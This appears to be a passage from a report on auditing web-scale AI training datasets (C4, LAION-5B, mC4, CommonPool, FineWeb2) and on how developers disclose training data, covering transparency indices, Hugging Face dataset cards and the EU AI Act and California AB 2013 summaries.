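Dodge and colleagues took 100,000 of the pages that the word list removed, grouped them by vocabulary, and found that only 31 percent were in largely sexual groups. Other groups were about medicine, science, law or politics. The researchers also used a model trained on tweets to guess each document's dialect. The word list had removed 42 percent of the documents that the model classed as African American English and 32 percent of those it classed as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 percent for white-aligned English. The model may misjudge web pages, but its errors would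 have to be very large to produce this gap by themselves.

None of this contradicted the recipe. Anyone could read the word list, but they had to look at the removed pages to learn its effect.

The developers of *BloombergGPT* (2023), a language model for finance, cited the audit's finding about patents but still judged C4's documents to be high quality. They took 138 billion tokens from C4, about 19 percent of their training data.

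### LAION-5B

LAION-5B, a dataset made by the nonprofit LAION, consists of about 5.85 billion links to images, with captions, taken from Common Crawl. Anyone training a model on it downloads the images from those links. When the dataset's safety came into question, LAION (2023) said that it had used "rigorous filters" to remove illegal content before release. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, said that LAION had used a program to judge what each image showed and compared the results with a set of keywords. He thought some of the keywords were poorly chosen.

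Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (December 2023) reported many hundreds of known instances of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in the dataset. The team examined more than 32 million entries, about half a percent of the total, and validated 1,008 images as CSAM, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023).

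The researchers detected abuse images mainly by looking for matches with known files. Child-protection organisations keep databases of fingerprints, which are short codes computed from images that experts have already identified as abuse material. A program computes the code for another image and checks it against the database. Some fingerprints match only an identical file, while others, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, can also match altered copies. Matching fingerprints meant that the researchers did not have to view any abuse images, as Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where possible. The team also used classifiers and similarity searches to find further candidates, and outside experts verified many that were not in the databases.

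Thiel told Hendrix that about 30 percent of the links the team checked were dead, and guessed that the true number was two to five times what the team had found. He also said that LAION could have removed every known instance if it had worked with a child-safety organisation while building the dataset.

LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION (2024) reports that two child-protection organisations supplied 16.2 million fingerprints, which it compared with those it had already computed for its images, so it did not have to open any suspect links. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from Stanford. LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit and says that this figure refutes claims of many thousands. The limit holds only for material that its partners knew about by July 2024. Thiel's estimate also allowed for images that had disappeared from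 the web and images that no one had yet reported, so it is compatible with LAION's count.

The counts also show how much exact matching can miss. The two organisations' lists matched at most 1,147 of the 2,236 links, so at least 1,089 were found only with the help of a list from Thiel. Many of those were probably resized or re-saved copies of known images.

Thiel had worried that a public record of the removed links would help people find the material. LAION therefore removed about 65 million entries, most of them harmless, so that anyone comparing the old and new versions can't tell which ones linked to illegal content. It also concluded that "current state-of-the-art filters alone are not reliable enough" for data collected on this scale.

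### Wrong language labels

Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021), in *Quality at a Glance*, checked five public datasets, each described as covering between 41 and 166 languages. Three contain pairs of sentences for training translation systems, and the other two, OSCAR and mC4, contain ordinary web text. The researchers recruited 51 volunteers who together knew roughly 70 languages. For each language they checked, they recorded whether up to 100 random lines were in the right language, in another language, or not language at all. For the translation datasets, they also checked whether the two sentences in each pair meant the same thing.

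| Dataset | Languages checked | Languages with under half of lines correct | Correct lines, averaged by language | Correct lines, weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 65 | 44 | 29% | 54% |
| ParaCrawl | 21 | 4 | 76% | 83% |
| WikiMatrix | 20 | 19 | 24% | 51% |
| OSCAR | 51 | 11 | 87% | 99% |
| mC4 | 48 | 9 | 72% | 93% |

Fifteen of the 205 samples had no correct lines. Much of the text labeled Shona in mC4 was Kinyarwanda, and much of the text labeled Hawaiian was Twi, a language of Ghana. In a sixth dataset, 48 of the 417 language codes were for sign languages, but their files contained ordinary text, mostly in English or Spanish. The likely cause was web pages that included videos with sign-language interpreters.

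The last two columns help explain why few people had noticed. More than 63 percent of mC4's lines are in its eight largest languages, all of which were nearly perfect. A figure for the whole dataset therefore mostly describes the common languages and can hide a complete failure in a rare language or an obscure subject.

Software could not easily repair the labels. Kreutzer and colleagues tried filtering the worst parts of CCAligned with a better language detector. The median share of text in the right language rose from 14 to 44 percent, but the filter also discarded most of the good text.

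People who didn't know a language could often spot problems in its data. On CCAligned, they agreed with speakers 79 percent of the time about whether a line was correct. Checking 100 lines took between two minutes and two hours.

### A safeguard that its makers had measured

CommonPool is a dataset of 12.8 billion images with captions, also taken from Common Crawl. Its datasheet, in *DataComp* (2023), is more candid than most. Its makers consider it "highly likely that there is sensitive data" in the collection. They used a program to find faces, which the download software blurs by default. They warned that the program "could fail" and reported a recall of 90.5 percent when they tested it.

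Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, checked the safeguard by downloading 12.8 million random entries, 0.1 percent of the total. They estimate that the program missed real human faces in at least 100 million images across the full dataset.

This is roughly what the datasheet implied. If one image in twelve shows a face, a program that misses 9.5 percent of them will miss about 100 million. In one group of 139 images with faces, the auditors found that 20, or 14 percent, had no blurring, which is a little worse than the makers' 9.5 percent. Few people reading "90.5 percent" would have pictured 100 million exposed faces, so the audit added useful information even though the original answer was honest.

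Hong and colleagues also looked for private documents by searching the text in the images and captions for words such as "resume" and reading the results. Of 3,634 images, 805 showed real résumés or cover letters, and the researchers could match 168 of these to someone with a public profile online. From this they estimate that the full dataset has at least 136,000 such images. They describe their results as lower limits because their tools miss personal details that don't follow a standard pattern and they analysed only English text.

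### What the auditors already knew how to recognise

Most of these findings began with something the auditors could search for. Dodge and colleagues had website names, test questions and the word list. Thiel had fingerprints, and Hong and colleagues had document keywords and the standard formats of identity numbers. Kreutzer's volunteers had nothing specific to search for, but the errors were so common that 100 lines were enough to reveal them.

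In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) gave a language model tools for exploring the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a multilingual counterpart of FineWeb. They asked it to look for systematic defects without telling it which kinds to expect. The model could count things across all 26.5 million documents but could read only 300 in each run. Each of the three main runs cost less than $3.

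The model found a network of machine-generated pages that had passed the published filters. These pages made up 5.3 percent of the documents and 12.3 percent of the words. FineWeb2's makers had warned that they could not test every language and had asked users to check the ones they knew. A Slovak speaker read samples from the model's seven findings and confirmed six of them.

Even the smallest confirmed finding covered 0.12 percent of the corpus, or about 32,000 documents. When Šuppa and colleagues instead showed the same model 300 documents with low language-detection scores, it found a group of only 1,717 spam pages. Those pages were easier to find because the pipeline had already marked them as doubtful, which it would not do for a dangerous page in fluent Slovak. The researchers also don't know how many defects they missed.

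Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy argue in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) that small samples can miss rare clusters of harmful text. They built a search index for 1.5 terabytes of FineWeb2 text in four languages and could query it in under two seconds. The system can find a phrase that occurs only once, but the user has to supply the phrase. Their test searches started from lists of terms, such as keywords for misinformation.

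Classifiers can recognise meaning as well as wording. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify 3 million pages from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. The model labelled between 2.1 and 4.1 percent as toxic, so even C4, which had been filtered with a word list, contained a good deal of harmful text. Against human labels, the model's recall was 79 percent overall but only 57 percent for the category that includes conspiracy theories and health misinformation.

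These recall figures may be too high because Mendu and colleagues took the harmful test pages from a pool that an earlier prompt had flagged. Harmful pages that the prompt missed were left out of the test, so they could not lower the measured recall. The five categories cover hate and violence, ideological harm, sexual content, illegal activities and self-harm. The toxic label includes some practical instructions for causing harm, such as detailed guides to fraud, but no category is specifically for dangerous scientific knowledge.

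Auditors would need to define hazardous information before they could search for it, which would be harder for them than it was for the child-protection organisations. An abuse image is illegal wherever it appears, but a passage about a laboratory method may be harmless in one document and worrying in another that adds a few details. People also reword, translate and summarise text, and each version would have a different fingerprint even if it contained the same dangerous information.

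A list of known hazardous documents would still be useful. Experts could share fingerprints without sharing the documents, as LAION's partners did with images, and dataset makers could remove exact copies without reading them. LAION's partners drew on years of reports from the public and from companies. Anyone compiling a list of hazardous documents would have to decide which lawful scientific texts belong on it, and the list would miss any document the experts had never seen.

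Another option is to have a capable model read every page. Šuppa and colleagues estimated that this would cost between $12,000 and $90,000 for their 26.5 million documents, even if the model saw only the first 400 characters of each. At the same prices, the 9.7 billion web documents in the Olmo 3 pool would cost between about $4.5 million and $33 million. A large AI company could afford that, and a smaller specialised classifier would be much cheaper, but a dangerous passage could easily come after the first 400 characters. To measure how much the model misses, the auditors would also need a fair set of rare, dangerous pages, which is difficult to collect.

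None of the audits described here looked specifically for dangerous scientific knowledge, so the fact that they reported none in C4 or FineWeb2 is not evidence that either corpus is free of it.

### Open data and corrections

In the interview with Hendrix, Thiel objected to the idea that open datasets are worse than secret ones, though these studies could easily give that impression. He said his team could examine LAION-5B only because its makers were transparent about their training data, and he suspected that other image generators had the same problem to varying degrees. Šuppa and colleagues similarly note that several of the defects they found were visible only because FineWeb2 publishes so much information about each document.

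Openness also led to corrections. LAION removed the links and published a way for others to clean their copies. The Slovak team released its findings as automatic tests, which check all 26.5 million documents in 0.7 seconds, so the makers of a later version could run them before release. But Dodge and colleagues planned to keep their C4 search tool online only until the end of 2021. Correcting a dataset also doesn't change models already trained on it, and Thiel said in the same interview that he knew of no models withdrawn because of his findings.

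Companies with private data can run the same checks. Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) reports that Amazon found hundreds of thousands of suspected items in 2025 and removed them before training. A researcher at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that all of Amazon's reports came from matches with known files.

Amazon did not say where the material came from. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 1.1 million reports from Amazon's AI services that year and says none contained information it could act on. Other developers may be using the same sources but can't tell from Amazon's reports which ones to check.

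## Surveys of what developers disclose

Auditing training data requires access to it, and the developers of most well-known models don't publish theirs. Researchers can still survey the documents that developers do publish and count how many basic questions a reader could answer from them. These surveys cover many more models and datasets than anyone has audited.

### Scoring the documents for 41 models

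*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) scores the official documentation of 41 language models from 17 families, such as Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute's OLMo, on 24 yes-or-no indicators. The indicators come from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual scorecard of AI companies by researchers at Stanford and other universities. Seven cover how the developer acquired its pretraining data, three how it processed the data, and five the data's properties, such as size and mix of languages. The other nine cover computing power, training methods, any earlier model the new one derives from, and overlap between the training data and the tests.

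A model gets a point for an indicator only if its documents meet the whole definition. ChatGPT collected the evidence and proposed scores, and both researchers then checked every score against the sources. The second checker could see the first one's decisions, so the study has no independent measure of how reliable the scores are.

The average score was 8.90 out of 24. The 27 open-weight models averaged 5.19, and the 14 fully open ones, whose developers also release training code and enough information to obtain the data, averaged 16.07. Islam and Zaman point out that some of this gap follows from the definitions, because publishing code and data earns points and also makes a model fully open. The table shows how many models in each group met some of the indicators.

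| Indicator | Open-weight models (of 27) | Fully open models (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the training data | 23 | 14 |
| Purpose of each processing step | 14 | 14 |
| Methods of acquiring data | 5 | 14 |
| Largest public sources | 1 | 8 |
| Mix of languages | 2 | 0 |
| Mix of subject domains | 0 | 3 |
| Overlap with test data | 0 | 0 |

Developers usually report how much text they used but seldom what it was about. Even a full answer on subject domains can be brief, because rough shares of categories such as news, social media and code satisfy the definition. Developers have to list only the languages that make up at least 1 percent of documents. In a training run of 20 trillion tokens, like that of Nvidia's largest model, a language just below that threshold could have nearly 200 billion tokens, more than all of C4.

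Like the datasheet questions, the 24 indicators don't cover hazardous content. The closest one is about the purpose of each processing step, so a developer that had filtered out dangerous material would need to say so to earn the point.

Only the overlap indicator requires a developer to search its corpus for particular text, which is also what someone would do to find a particular dangerous page. No model earned credit for it, though its definition is strict. Meta searched the training data of Llama 3.1 for runs of eight tokens from important tests and published results, but got no credit because it had not covered every test it reported.

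Other zero scores are even easier to misread. No model got the point for giving outsiders access to its data, although anyone can download the Olmo 3 corpus. To earn it, a developer must name an independent organisation that has access, and making the data public apparently didn't count.

### How the Llama reports changed

Islam and Zaman also compared each model with the previous one in its family. In 24 comparisons, the total score fell 11 times, rose 6 times and stayed the same 7 times. The later models lost 38 points for individual indicators and gained 28. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over six releases. Llama's fell and then partly recovered, but the newly disclosed information was different from what had been dropped.

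| Release | Total (of 24) | Acquisition (of 7) | Processing (of 3) | Description of the training mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 (2023) | 10 | 2 | 3 | Seven named sources, with the share of each |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 6 | 1 | 0 | A new mix of publicly available sources |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 8 | 0 | 3 | Four broad categories, with the share of each |

Meta reported that Llama 1's training mix was 67 percent Common Crawl, 15 percent C4, 4.5 percent each from GitHub, Wikipedia and books, 2.5 percent research preprints and 2 percent from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. C4 also comes from Common Crawl, so that archive supplied 82 percent of the mix. Llama 1 is the only open-weight model in the study that received the point for naming its largest public sources.

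The Llama 3.1 mix is half general knowledge, a quarter maths and reasoning, 17 percent code and 8 percent multilingual text. These categories don't show where Meta got the text. Meta described its processing in much more detail than for Llama 2, including a language detector that covers 176 languages, but did not report how much text was in each.

A reader who wants to know whether Llama 1 trained on an obscure page could look for it in the named collections. For Llama 3.1, the reader could check whether the page would have passed some of the filters, but not whether Meta had collected it.

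A developer could lose a point without withdrawing a document, and the Llama 1 report is still available. Islam and Zaman gave credit for older documents only when the developer had explicitly said that they still applied. This seems fair, because a shared name is weak evidence that two models were trained on the same data. But in some of the 38 losses, nothing may have changed and the developer may not have thought to say so. Islam and Zaman recommend that developers list, for each release, which earlier descriptions still apply.

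Total scores can also stay the same while individual scores change. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 both scored 17, but Olmo 3 gained three points, including the one for subject domains, and lost three others.

### The largest companies

The Transparency Index scores companies on 100 indicators, from training data to how customers use the finished model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed 13 companies on their main models as of May 2025, so the results predate the models those companies sell now.

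The companies scored worst on the properties of their training data, averaging 15 percent. Eight of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, earned none of the five points for size, languages, subject domains, outside access and replicability. IBM earned all five, and the other twelve companies averaged about 8 percent.

The average score for data acquisition was 31 percent. AI21 Labs scored 92 percent in that category but zero on data properties, so a company can explain where its data came from without disclosing its composition. A year earlier, AI21 Labs had reported a corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens. Only IBM named its sources of licensed data, although journalists have reported many licensing deals.

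The average overall score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Much of the drop could be due to changes in the method. Fifty-five indicators were new, and some of the others became stricter. Only 7 companies wrote their own reports, compared with 14 the year before, and companies that write their own score about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers write. Cases where a company stopped publishing a particular fact, as AI21 did with its corpus size, are better evidence of a decline in disclosure.

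Some companies were not scored, including Nvidia, which declined to take part. Its 19-category breakdown of the training data for Nemotron 3 Ultra is still more than most of the scored companies provide.

The decline also appears in downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models with disclosed, available training data received 79.3 percent of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 and 39 percent in 2025. This share measures popularity, so it could fall without any developer disclosing less, if users moved to newer models from companies that had never published their data.

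### Cards on Hugging Face

Dataset cards are easier to count because they are all in one place and Hugging Face suggests a common structure. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined all 24,065 datasets on the site in March 2023. About 58 percent had a card, but nearly half of those cards were empty, so 30.9 percent of datasets had documentation.

The gap in documentation was smaller when measured by downloads, because the documented datasets accounted for 95 percent of them. Of the cards for the 100 most downloaded documented datasets, 86 percent had content in all five suggested sections, compared with 7.9 percent of the cards for datasets with no downloads.

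The popular cards were much less thorough about problems with the data. The section on social impact, bias and limitations made up 2.1 percent of their text, while the sections on the data's description and structure together made up about 70 percent.

By September 2026 the site had grown to 1.03 million datasets, 71 percent of which had a card, according to *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026). The study checked only that the file existed, so its figure should be compared with the 58 percent from 2023. It also cites *Regulatory compliance-readiness in the AI Supply Chain* (Kapitsaki, 2026), which looked more closely at 11,682 popular datasets. Only 3.47 percent of those cards described the source data, and 6.81 percent had a section on bias and limitations.

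Records that trace data back to its origin are rarer still. Sivizaca Conde, Rößler-von Saß and colleagues (2026), in *The Operationalization Gap*, found complete chains of such records exceptionally rare on the platforms they studied. Completeness was more closely related to how much attention a dataset got on the platform than to how much it was used to train models. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that 7.1 percent of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face list a training dataset in their metadata. The share whose developers disclose one is probably higher, since a developer can name a dataset in the text of the model card and leave the metadata field blank.

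### Filled in, but is it true?

These studies all measure whether a document contains an answer. Yang and colleagues looked for section titles and checked that the sections were not empty. Islam and Zaman read the answers closely, but only to see whether they met the definitions. The same is true of the completeness marks in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), a scoring grid for the summaries that EU law requires.

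These surveys can miss many problems in the data because the researchers didn't look at it. LAION could have earned a point for explaining the purpose of its filter against illegal images, although the filter let some through. A developer that reported its mix of languages to two significant figures, with a note on the detector it used, would meet the indicator even if its labels were as wrong as some of mC4's.

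The surveys are more reliable about missing information, though a zero can also mean that the researchers failed to find something. Wan and colleagues ran an AI agent alongside their own search for six companies that had not submitted reports. The agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed for an average of 13 indicators per company, and the researchers did better on 8. But the agent added almost nothing on training data and computing power, because most of that information is in a few long technical documents that the researchers had read carefully. The low scores on training data are therefore unlikely to result from a poor search.

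A zero also says nothing about what a company did. A developer may have removed dangerous text very thoroughly and not written about it.

### Why people leave documentation undone

Some of the gaps are due to ordinary working conditions. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024), a review of proposed frameworks and of studies with practitioners, found that people who build AI systems often accept that documentation could be worth the effort but give it low priority if their employer doesn't reward it. They rush it when they are short of time, and it fits badly with the tools and routines they already use.

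*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that about nine in ten datasets had a description and a count of their items, but hardly any had an analysis of how the dataset might affect the people in it. This may be because developers can write a description from what they already know and count the items with a program, whereas an impact analysis takes investigation and may produce results they don't like.

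Finding out whether a web corpus contains hazardous material takes a large investigation. Few people would do one just to complete a form, so better templates alone probably wouldn't produce many answers.

### Why companies say less

Large AI companies can afford to write documentation, but some choose not to disclose much, most often citing competition. For 27 of the Index's 100 indicators, Anthropic said the information is "proprietary and not disclosed publicly to protect competitive advantages" and intellectual property. Google withheld information on 30 and sometimes gave more specific reasons, such as protecting trade secrets about computing power and model design. Hohensinner and colleagues also attribute developers' secrecy about data to economic and proprietary concerns.

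Competition is a believable reason to withhold mixture proportions, since a rival could copy a carefully tuned blend without doing the tuning. But a list of the broad subjects that a company tried to remove would be of little use to a competitor.

Open Future's *AI Act fails to set meaningful dataset transparency standards* (2024) argues that access to training datasets makes competition more equal. That may be a good reason for a government to require disclosure, but it won't persuade a leading company to disclose voluntarily, because the company wants to keep its advantage.

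Wan and colleagues point to IBM as evidence that the market allows much more openness. IBM earned every point for how it built its model. It advertises its care over training data to business customers, who take on some of the risk when they build on a model. IBM also has less to lose from openness, because its Granite models are small and don't compete with the strongest ones.

Lawsuits are another likely reason for not disclosing data, though companies seldom say so. Wan and colleagues suggest that the copyright cases discourage disclosure, and they note that Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. A company facing such a suit has an obvious motive not to publish a list of the books it used. The motive is strongest for the most contentious sources, which outsiders also have most reason to ask about. Lawsuits are a much weaker excuse for leaving out the mix of languages or the removal of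 dangerous material, since a company can describe both without naming anyone's work.

Google's main argument about misuse concerns data poisoning, in which someone plants text in a source they expect a developer to train on. The risk is real, but language models are widely known to train on Wikipedia and popular websites, so naming them would tell an attacker very little. The dates when a company copies each source, or the exact rules of its filters, would help an attacker more, so a company could reasonably keep those private and publish the rest.

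Google and Anthropic both disclosed enough about how they protect their models from theft to earn the Index's point on that topic. Wan and colleagues argue that disclosing this much does little or no harm to security.

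## Training-data disclosures required by law

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that release a new general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a summary of the content used to train it. California's AB 2013 has required a similar summary since January 2026. Both laws mainly concern copyright and personal data. A company can comply with either one without disclosing whether its training data includes hazardous text or whether it tried to remove any.

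### The EU public summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of training content, written on a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The Commission published the template in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), nine days before the requirement took effect.

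The Commission gives five reasons for the summary. It should give copyright holders enough information to enforce their rights, and make it easier for people whose personal data a company scraped to exercise their own rights. Businesses that build on a model could check how diverse its training data is. Researchers could study "the potential risks and harms associated with the data used". The Commission also hopes for more competitive markets, for example because users would know when a company had trained on their data.

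The summary has three parts:

- General information: the company, the model, the types and amounts of data, and the languages.
- Data sources: public datasets, private datasets, pages the company crawled itself, user data, synthetic data and anything else.
- Data processing: how the company respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

The public summary of training data required by the EU AI Act covers every stage of training, and makers of open models have to publish one too. The AI Office has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025, and they may leave gaps in these summaries if they explain why they can't get the information.

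The template leaves out a lot by design.

| Subject | What a company has to publish | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | One of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion | The number of tokens |
| Mix of sources | Nothing | The share from each source |
| Public datasets | The name of each one that makes up more than 3 percent of the public data of its type | The names of smaller ones |
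| Data licensed from copyright holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video | Who licensed it and what it contains |
| The company's own crawl | The domains in the top 10 percent by amount of content | All other domains |
| Filtering | Steps to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content | Filtering for any other reason |

The size ranges are too broad to separate very different corpora. C4 has 156 billion tokens and the Olmo 3 mix has 5.93 trillion, but both fall in the same range. The ranges also refer to the data after filtering, so a reader can't use them to calculate a removal rate. The 3 percent threshold is high for a large corpus. A company with 10 trillion tokens of public text could leave out the name of a dataset with 300 billion, almost twice the size of C4. Meta's voluntary report on Llama 1 gave more information about sources and proportions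 than a perfectly completed EU summary would.

The Commission says it had to protect trade secrets and that the Act's preamble calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" and not "technically detailed". It does encourage companies to tell anyone with a legitimate interest, on request, whether they scraped protected content from a domain that isn't on the published list and trained on it. A newspaper could use this to ask about its own site. A researcher worried about a site with dangerous instructions would have to argue that safety is a legitimate interest, and the company could still refuse because disclosure is voluntary.

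The AI Office can check whether a company has filled in the template correctly and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission rules out checking whether a company trained on any particular text.

The section on illegal content is the only one about removing harmful material. It mainly covers child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised use of copyrighted work, and companies need to describe their measures only in general terms. Most hazardous knowledge is lawful, so while a manual written for terrorists might count as terrorist content, a textbook containing much of the same information would not. The Commission also excludes "data selection practices" from this section, so a company that removed lawful scientific papers for safety reasons would not have to report the removal.

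According to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, companies will probably meet most of the Act's other requirements through confidential documents. Annex XI lists what the AI Office can request, including the data's origin, the number of data points, how the company selected and filtered them, and how it detects unsuitable sources. "Unsuitable" could cover hazardous text, although the annex doesn't mention it. An official could therefore learn much more about a company's filters than an outside researcher could, but would still be relying mostly on the company's own description.

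### Who has published a summary

Late in 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reported that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released new models with only brief descriptions of the training data, which fell far short of the template.

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin collects the summaries and grades them. *Quality Assessment* describes the method, which breaks the template into 242 questions. An evaluator scores each answer 1, 0.5 or 0, weighted by importance, and a second person verifies the scores. The scores produce two letter grades, one for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and one for usefulness (whether people can find the information and understand it well enough to act on it).

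By January 2026 the lab had found five documents. Four were labelled as public summaries, and the fifth, a Microsoft file about its Phi-4 model, resembled the template. In the section on public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The lab gave the file a D for transparency and an F for usefulness. Bria AI, which makes image models, got an A for usefulness even though it had little to disclose, because it trained only on licensed data. A summary can therefore get a high grade while giving very little information about content.

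More summaries appeared as enforcement approached. Google's first summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family is dated 2 July 2026, about eight months after the model reached the EU market. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before enforcement began. The AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries by 7 August. By early December its *GPAI Training Transparency* page listed 80, of which the lab had graded 64.

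| Model | Company or organisation | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | PleIAs | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus 1.5 | Swiss AI Initiative | B+ | A+ |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | Nvidia | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
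| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

No model from Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI has a usefulness grade above C. The best grades go mostly to small organisations that publish their data or use only licensed material.

The lab also lists 46 models that it thinks should have a summary but don't, and it calls this analysis preliminary. At least one entry is debatable, because Google names Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite among the models covered by its Gemini 3 Pro summary. The Commission lets models share a summary if their summaries would be identical, but the lab objects that Google's models differ too much for this. The list may also be incomplete, since Alibaba and Moonshot, two leading Chinese developers, have no models on it or on the list of published summaries. Four of IBM's Granite models are on the missing list, although IBM earned every point for training data in the 2025 Transparency Index,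 so a company can evidently disclose a lot without publishing the required form.

The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes problems with the summaries the lab had found by August. Most companies named Common Crawl but not the version, so readers couldn't tell which snapshots the companies had used. None listed the domains it had crawled, although the template explicitly requires this. Some summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI's, for example, were on a general help page about the AI Act rather than with its model documentation.

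The lab says on its results page that the AI Office is investigating whether companies have complied, citing the news site Euractiv.

### Filtering in three of the summaries

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated a month after enforcement began. OpenAI ticks the box for more than 10 trillion tokens and describes the text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". Its measures against illegal content "may include automated filtering, keyword-based rules, hash-matching, and model-based classifiers". A reader can't tell from this which of the four OpenAI used, what the classifiers looked for or how much they removed. "Safety" could mean removing pornography, dangerous chemistry or both.

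OpenAI is more specific about copyright, naming a US government list of notorious piracy sites that it used when deciding which domains to exclude. For its own crawl, it gives categories of site, including academic, research and patent repositories, instead of domain names, which doesn't help anyone look for a particular page.

OpenAI's summary gives the period of the company's own crawling as roughly March 2013 to May 2026, but OpenAI was founded in December 2015. The earliest pages probably came from someone else's crawl, which belongs in a different part of the template.

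Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) names no datasets. In the field for large public datasets, Google lists the educational, government, legal and research sectors. It reports "safety filtering in-line with Google's commitment to advancing AI safely and responsibly", and adds that the process "may involve filtering irrelevant or harmful content", such as pornography, violence and child sexual abuse material. The wording is nearly the same as in Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, a voluntary document, but there Google wrote that the process "involves, on a case-by-case basis," such filtering, so the version required by law, if anything, commits Google to less.

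The lab's usefulness grade is slightly higher for Gemini 3 Pro than for GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI names at least one dataset. Each grade combines so many questions that it is a poor guide to any one of them.

The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), for Apertus 1.5, is much more detailed. The institute reports 17 trillion tokens of text, links to each of its main datasets and points to a complete list elsewhere. It says it removed toxic documents before training, and it names the type of classifier and the source of the classifier's training data, a collection from PleIAs. Because the institute identified that source, readers can see which kinds of text the collection labels as toxic and infer that the filter, like the PleIAs classifier for Common Corpus, probably wouldn't catch calm technical writing about a dangerous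 subject.

Naming datasets also helps outsiders ask better questions about illegal content. One of the institute's image sources is a set of 12 million images selected from LAION, and Thiel's team had found child abuse images in LAION-5B. For images, the institute's section on illegal content lists only deduplication, format conversion and other common processing. The selection may well contain no abuse images, but a child-protection organisation would know which files to check. It couldn't learn that from OpenAI's or Google's summaries.

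Even the Swiss summary is incomplete. The institute ticks "yes" for using its own crawlers and creating synthetic data but gives no details of either.

The EU could have included a broader question about harmful data in its public template. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* model card has a field, with no equivalent in the template, for how the company dealt with "other types of potentially harmful data". NVIDIA briefly answers that it used a guard model, a classifier for unsafe content, but doesn't list the subjects the classifier covers.

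### California's AB 2013

AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI that Californians can use to post a high-level summary of their training datasets on their websites. The summary must include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the types of data, and when the developer collected the data and first used them. Developers must also state whether the data include copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data, and whether they cleaned or processed the data. They can give the number of data points as a general range, and there is no official form for the summary.

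Johnston's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* examines what Anthropic posted. Anthropic describes its datasets as having "billions of tokens of text data, images, and multimedia content". That would have been a fair description of C4 in 2019, but by 2024 Meta had used about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3. The law also requires developers to state whether their datasets include aggregate consumer information. Anthropic answers that they "may include aggregate consumer information to the extent such information is present", which would be true of any dataset.

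Johnston suspects that Anthropic used its own chatbot to write the document, because of its style and an AI-text detector's result. The answers are too general to show that anyone examined the data before writing them. Johnston found OpenAI's and xAI's postings similarly vague, but considered Anthropic's the longest and, in many ways, the most detailed of the three.

Johnston also criticises the law, which requires developers to disclose details such as when they first used a dataset, but not whether it includes abuse material or information about biological weapons, or what they did to filter out such content. The closest requirement is to describe cleaning and processing. A developer could mention a hazard filter there, but a general sentence about quality filtering would probably satisfy the requirement.

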